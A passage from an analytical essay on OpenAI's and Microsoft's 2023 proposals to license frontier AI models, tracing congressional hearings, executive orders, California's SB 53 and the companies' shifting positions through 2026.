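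Booker was concerned about corporate concentration, which he thought would be a problem with or without a license. He noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic. Altman agreed that only a few companies would have the resources to train frontier models, and saw both benefits and dangers in that. One benefit was that the government would have fewer companies to watch. This is a reasonable point about enforcement, but it also means that a regulator's work could be easier if no new competitors appeared.

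Kapoor and Narayanan went further and called the lobbying for licenses itself a form of capture. If it succeeded, they argued, AI companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. They also expected licensing to concentrate the industry, which would create its own safety problems. Thousands of applications already ran on GPT-3.5, so an attacker who found a weakness in that model could exploit it in all of them. If many employers screened résumés with the same model, it could reject the same applicant at all of them.

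There is some tension between the critics' two main claims, that governments could not enforce licensing and that licensing would reduce competition. Both can be true if honest companies obey the law and malicious ones ignore it. A startup with investors and an office in California would have to apply for a license, while a criminal group or a foreign developer might operate without one. That would be the worst result for the public, which would lose competition and gain little safety. It is less likely for models that need a very large datacenter, since such datacenters are hard to hide.

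Altman replied to the charge of regulatory capture that the burden would fall on the leaders. This is a strong reply, because capture usually gives established firms rules that they already meet and their smaller rivals do not. OpenAI's proposed rule would have applied first to its own next model and exempted most of its competitors. OpenAI had also accepted that the agency could take its license away. Some critics thought the plan was too narrow to provide adequate oversight. Brookings called licensing "especially insufficient" if it covered only the most capable models. The proposal could still have protected OpenAI even if Altman was sincere about the dangers. Marcus, who sat next to him at the hearing, told the senators that his sincerity was plain.

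The exemption is most useful to developers who don't intend to reach the frontier. A company that approaches the threshold would lose it just as it became a serious competitor to OpenAI or Google. It would then have to notify the regulator, pay for risk assessments and outside tests, and, under Microsoft's plan, find a licensed datacenter. Alternatively, it could stay below the threshold or sell itself to a licensed company. Howard similarly objected that a newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing one. That objection applies to a fixed threshold that the leaders have already passed, but less to OpenAI's June wording, which might let a newcomer match an approved model, though not surpass it, without a license.

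The burden of a license on smaller developers depends on its cost relative to the cost of training. If a license cost $10 million, it would add a tenth to the cost of a $100 million training run, which is about what Howard thought a leading model cost in 2023. If better methods cut the cost of training to $10 million, the same license would double a newcomer's bill. Established companies would pay for licenses too, but they would already have compliance staff, approved datacenters and income from earlier models. Falling training costs normally help new competitors, but they would also make the license a more important barrier. A regulator could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties as a developer grew, or by paying for the tests itself. Altman's "different framework" for weaker models could have become a first step toward phased duties, but neither company proposed a gradual scale.

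The companies also expected to help write the rules. Microsoft wrote that "we and other leading AI developers" would need to share their knowledge to help governments define the licensing threshold, and it promised to help define the requirements for a license. Altman offered Senator Kennedy a list of tests. Governments needed this help in 2023 because the developers knew much more about their models than anyone outside. But a small change in the threshold could determine whether a company's existing product needed a license or only its competitor's next one did. Tests based on OpenAI's or Microsoft's internal procedures would also be cheaper for those companies than for a developer that worked differently.

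There is also no neutral technical definition that would remove the problem. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) says that putting a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities" into practice is neither self-evident nor value-neutral, and is sometimes not technically feasible. In Altman's example of persuasion, people would disagree about how much influence over a person's beliefs is dangerous.

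Stanford HAI recommended that developers report harmful incidents and that outside auditors, overseen by the government, check their claims. The government could then learn about the risks without drastically expanding its own capacity. Altman also wanted independent audits, and Microsoft wanted academics to test its models. Neither said who would choose and pay the auditors, or whether smaller developers and open-source researchers would have a say in setting the licensing threshold.

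## What became of the proposals, June 2023 to December 2026

As of December 2026, no US law requires a license to train or release a frontier model. Governments adopted milder parts of the 2023 proposals, mainly duties to notify, test and disclose. Altman and Smith stopped asking for licenses, and in May 2025 both warned senators against requiring government approval before release.

### Reactions in the summer of 2023

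Google opposed a new regulator in a June filing with the Commerce Department agency that had also received OpenAI's comment. It asked for "a hub-and-spoke approach" rather than "a 'Department of AI'", with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advising existing regulators, according to Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI disagree on government oversight of AI*. The Food and Drug Administration could examine a medical product built on a frontier model, but no agency would be responsible for the model itself, so nobody could license it. NIST could not take on that role because it lacks enforcement powers, as Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* pointed out.

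*OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME on 20 June, reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger rules. OpenAI had argued that its general-purpose systems should not count as "high risk", a category with strict legal duties, and it succeeded, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*.

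The dates weaken the charge of hypocrisy. OpenAI told TIME that it sent its comments in September 2022, at the request of EU policymakers, and based them on its experience with GPT-3. That was eight months before Altman's testimony, and his licensing plan would also have exempted GPT-3. The lobbying shows that OpenAI resisted strict rules for its existing products, but it is much weaker evidence of whether Altman meant what he told the Senate about future ones.

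The final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, but they don't need a license.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that Howard criticized, came out in July 2023. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, wrote it with more than twenty others, including Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were not writing on behalf of their employers. The paper recommended that governments help develop safety standards, require registration and reporting, and have some way to make developers comply, such as licensing or a supervisory authority with the power to penalize them. Anderljung and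 his colleagues thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023 but might be justified if later models posed severe enough risks to public safety. They were more cautious about licensing than Microsoft, which had already endorsed it.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for a US AI law, with a licensing regime as its first item. Under the text released by Blumenthal's office, companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest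 rules.

The senators went further than either company. Their text covers GPT-4, which it gives as an example and which was already on the market, although Altman had told Hirono that licensing was not for existing models. It also covers facial recognition systems, which are not frontier models. The text requires companies to register and lists conditions for a license, but it does not include a requirement that a company have the license before it releases a model.

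Hawley had opposed a new agency in May and wanted a right to sue instead, but the framework included both. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress did not pass any. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed either. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing program.

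### Smith's testimony of 12 September 2023

Smith endorsed the framework when he testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee. In his written statement, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), he called it "a strong and positive step" and supported both the licensing regime and the independent body. He also repeated most of Microsoft's blueprint, including licensed datacenters, safety brakes and KY3C. In his answers to senators, which are in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he went beyond the blueprint in several places.

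The blueprint had left unclear whether a developer would need permission to train a model or only to release it. When Ossoff asked, Smith said the license should mostly be "a license to deploy". Developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration certifying a new Boeing plane before United Airlines can fly it. A future "GPT-12" could need a similar certificate before release. This was the weaker version of the blueprint, and it left the datacenter license as the main protection against theft of an unreleased model.

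Microsoft had wanted to leave most applications to existing law, but Smith now told Blumenthal that "certain applications that are highest risk" should need a license too. He still thought no single agency or license could deal with everything, and he wanted to leave drug approvals with the Food and Drug Administration.

Smith also acknowledged a problem with open-source models, which the blueprint had passed over. His written statement listed the effect on them among the details Congress needed to "deeply consider". At the hearing he imagined an academic who builds an open-source model that does only four things well but could help someone create a dangerous virus. It would need far less computing power than GPT-4, so a compute threshold might miss it. Smith called this a "conundrum" and said Microsoft was trying to build safeguards into its datacenters so that open-source models could run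 there safely. Those safeguards would not help if someone ran the model elsewhere. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the parameters of even very large models could fit on a big USB drive. He thought that governments could regulate how people use and deploy models, but that developers would go abroad if they could not create them in the United States.

Hawley pressed Smith on the minimum age of 13 for Microsoft's Bing chatbot. When he asked why parents should trust the company, Smith said he was not asking for trust and added, "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. Smith offered to discuss the age limit further but did not agree to raise it. This was a poor use of the licensing proposal, because Microsoft could have changed the limit without waiting for Congress, and a license based on dangerous capabilities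 would not necessarily have set one.

### What governments adopted instead

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained the model mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to report how they protected the model weights and share the results of their safety tests. The order therefore included the notice and some of the testing that the 2023 proposals called for, but developers did not have to pass the tests or wait for permission.

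Parts of the order resembled Microsoft's plan for datacenters, but those parts did not require a license to operate one. Companies had to report very large computing clusters and their locations, and the Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring developers to report quarterly but had not finalized it.

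A separate Biden rule, issued a week earlier, would have required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, again with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models, and developers could still have trained and released any model in the United States without permission. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies would have had to comply.

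California then passed SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on it, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

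SB 53 mainly kept the disclosure element of the 2023 proposals. It requires developers to report incidents after something has gone wrong, whereas Microsoft wanted notice before a large training run. Developers choose their own tests. California can punish a large developer for failing to follow its published framework, but cannot stop a release on the grounds that the framework is too weak.

By 2026, the federal government had a voluntary review process. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported in September that officials could get access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework for these reviews. OpenAI had submitted its forthcoming Astra model. Altman said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it." The process provides the pre-release testing he wanted in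 2023, but the law does not require it and the results are not published.

### The Senate hearing of May 2025

Altman and Smith testified together before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, opened the hearing by attacking European regulation and warning that the United States had to beat China. He later asked how much it would hurt the country's chances of winning if it followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

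Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He then discussed restrictions on training data, infrastructure and products, and said he was nervous about the government setting standards too early. Smith agreed and added that "we have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", including in the states.

The license Altman had proposed to Kennedy two years earlier was itself a form of prior approval. But Cruz's question was loaded. He asked about a "heavy-handed" process for AI in general, with no threshold, and the EU does not require government approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model. Altman could have distinguished such a process from a license for a few frontier models, but he did not mention his earlier proposal.

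Altman was more moderate with Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who thought nobody on the committee was proposing European-style approval. Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman answered, adding that as he had learned more about the world, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". He then said that airline passengers do not expect to do the safety testing themselves. In 2023 Smith had used aviation to explain why a frontier model might need a government certificate.

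### What OpenAI has asked for since

OpenAI had been moving away from state regulation before the hearing. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that Newsom later vetoed, arguing that rules for frontier AI should be federal. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration for a voluntary federal partnership that would give developers relief from state AI laws.

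In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI said that the leading developers should agree on shared safety principles and that common standards for evaluating control of AI could help. For AI about as capable as the systems of the time, it wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and no "50-state patchwork". That points toward federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, although OpenAI did not use the term. It asked for reporting and measurement by developers and governments, but not for licenses or mandatory outside verification.

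OpenAI treated superintelligence separately, as it had in 2023. The company wrote that if superintelligence arrived quickly, "typical regulation" probably could not do much, and developers would need to work closely with governments and their safety institutes. In the post, OpenAI kept the goal of public accountability but did not repeat its May 2023 proposal for an international authority.

OpenAI returned to supporting mandatory rules in June 2026. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal law based on state laws such as SB 53, with annual independent audits for large frontier developers and enforceable penalties. The law would preempt state laws covering the same frontier risks. The most capable models would also have to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, before public release.

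OpenAI's plan is much closer to Altman's 2023 testimony, and on some points it is more complete. OpenAI wanted to build up CAISI's staff and expertise before making evaluations compulsory, and to set a legal deadline for each one, which Microsoft's blueprint had lacked. But CAISI would evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A critical report could stop a release under a license, whereas OpenAI's plan would let the developer go ahead as long as it published the findings and explained its response.

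According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before the proposal came out, and two members of the House had a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI was therefore trying to influence legislation that others had already started.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to act before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" that would apply to a handful of leading developers and spare startups. He wanted common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting, but did not ask for licenses. He also supported industry standards and compatible international ones, including standards for when development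 should slow or stop. Standards for slowing or stopping resemble the 2023 idea of capping the growth of frontier capability, but Lehane did not propose an authority that could order a developer to stop.

Lehane was friendlier to state law than OpenAI had been in 2025. He wrote that states should "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted, and he endorsed four more California bills, including one that would require AI auditors to register. He still described federal law as the aim and referred to the June plan, which included preemption.

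### What Microsoft has done since

Smith's May 2025 warning about "pre-approval requirements" is the clearest later evidence of Microsoft's position on licensing. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026, its most detailed document on frontier models since then, is an internal policy and proposes no law.

Under the policy, Microsoft applies much of the blueprint to itself. It checks its most advanced models during and after the main training run, after further training and before deployment. If a model shows signs of frontier capabilities, the company tests it for five dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It rates the risk from each as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that bring the risk down to medium or low before release. If Microsoft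 cannot do that, it promises to pause development and deployment.

These are the "multiple checkpoints" that Microsoft wanted in 2023, and under the policy Microsoft itself decides at each one. Its staff choose when to bring in outside experts, and the company can revise the policy. Microsoft had argued in the blueprint that society should not depend on developers' self-restraint. Laws do affect the policy, since Microsoft runs its first checks on any model covered by the EU AI Act, SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, but the company still decides whether to release a model.

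### Retreat or consistency

Many observers saw the 2025 testimony as a retreat. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, called it "worlds away" from Altman's 2023 appearance and noted that he barely discussed AI safety. By then, OpenAI had more to lose from a delay. Altman told the committee that ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and the company was building the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project. Goldman reported that about half of the staff working on long-term AI risks had left by the summer of 2024, and that nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales by 2025.

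Politics had also changed. Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the committee's chairman saw even voluntary guidance as a threat to innovation. The blogger thezvi guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Altman said he had become more worried about regulation going too far, and nothing in the record rules that out.

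OpenAI's positions were arguably consistent. Altman told Hirono in 2023 that licensing was for future systems, which fits OpenAI's November 2025 request for light rules on existing AI. The company then asked for stricter rules as its models improved. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills because of the "recent jump in capabilities". Altman also told Axios that he had expected Congress to create a basic framework after his first testimony.

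This explains OpenAI's changing view of how much regulation AI needs, but not why it dropped the license. OpenAI's June 2023 wording could already have covered the next model after GPT-4. By September 2026 it had Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cyber capabilities. Instead of asking for licenses again, it asked for mandatory evaluations that could not block a release. This suggests that OpenAI had not just been waiting for systems dangerous enough to license.

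It is even harder to argue that Microsoft was consistent. Smith always wanted licensing to be quick, and he too was answering Cruz's question about a heavy-handed process. But in 2023 he had told senators that a developer should have to pass through a government "gate" before making a frontier model available, which is a pre-approval requirement.
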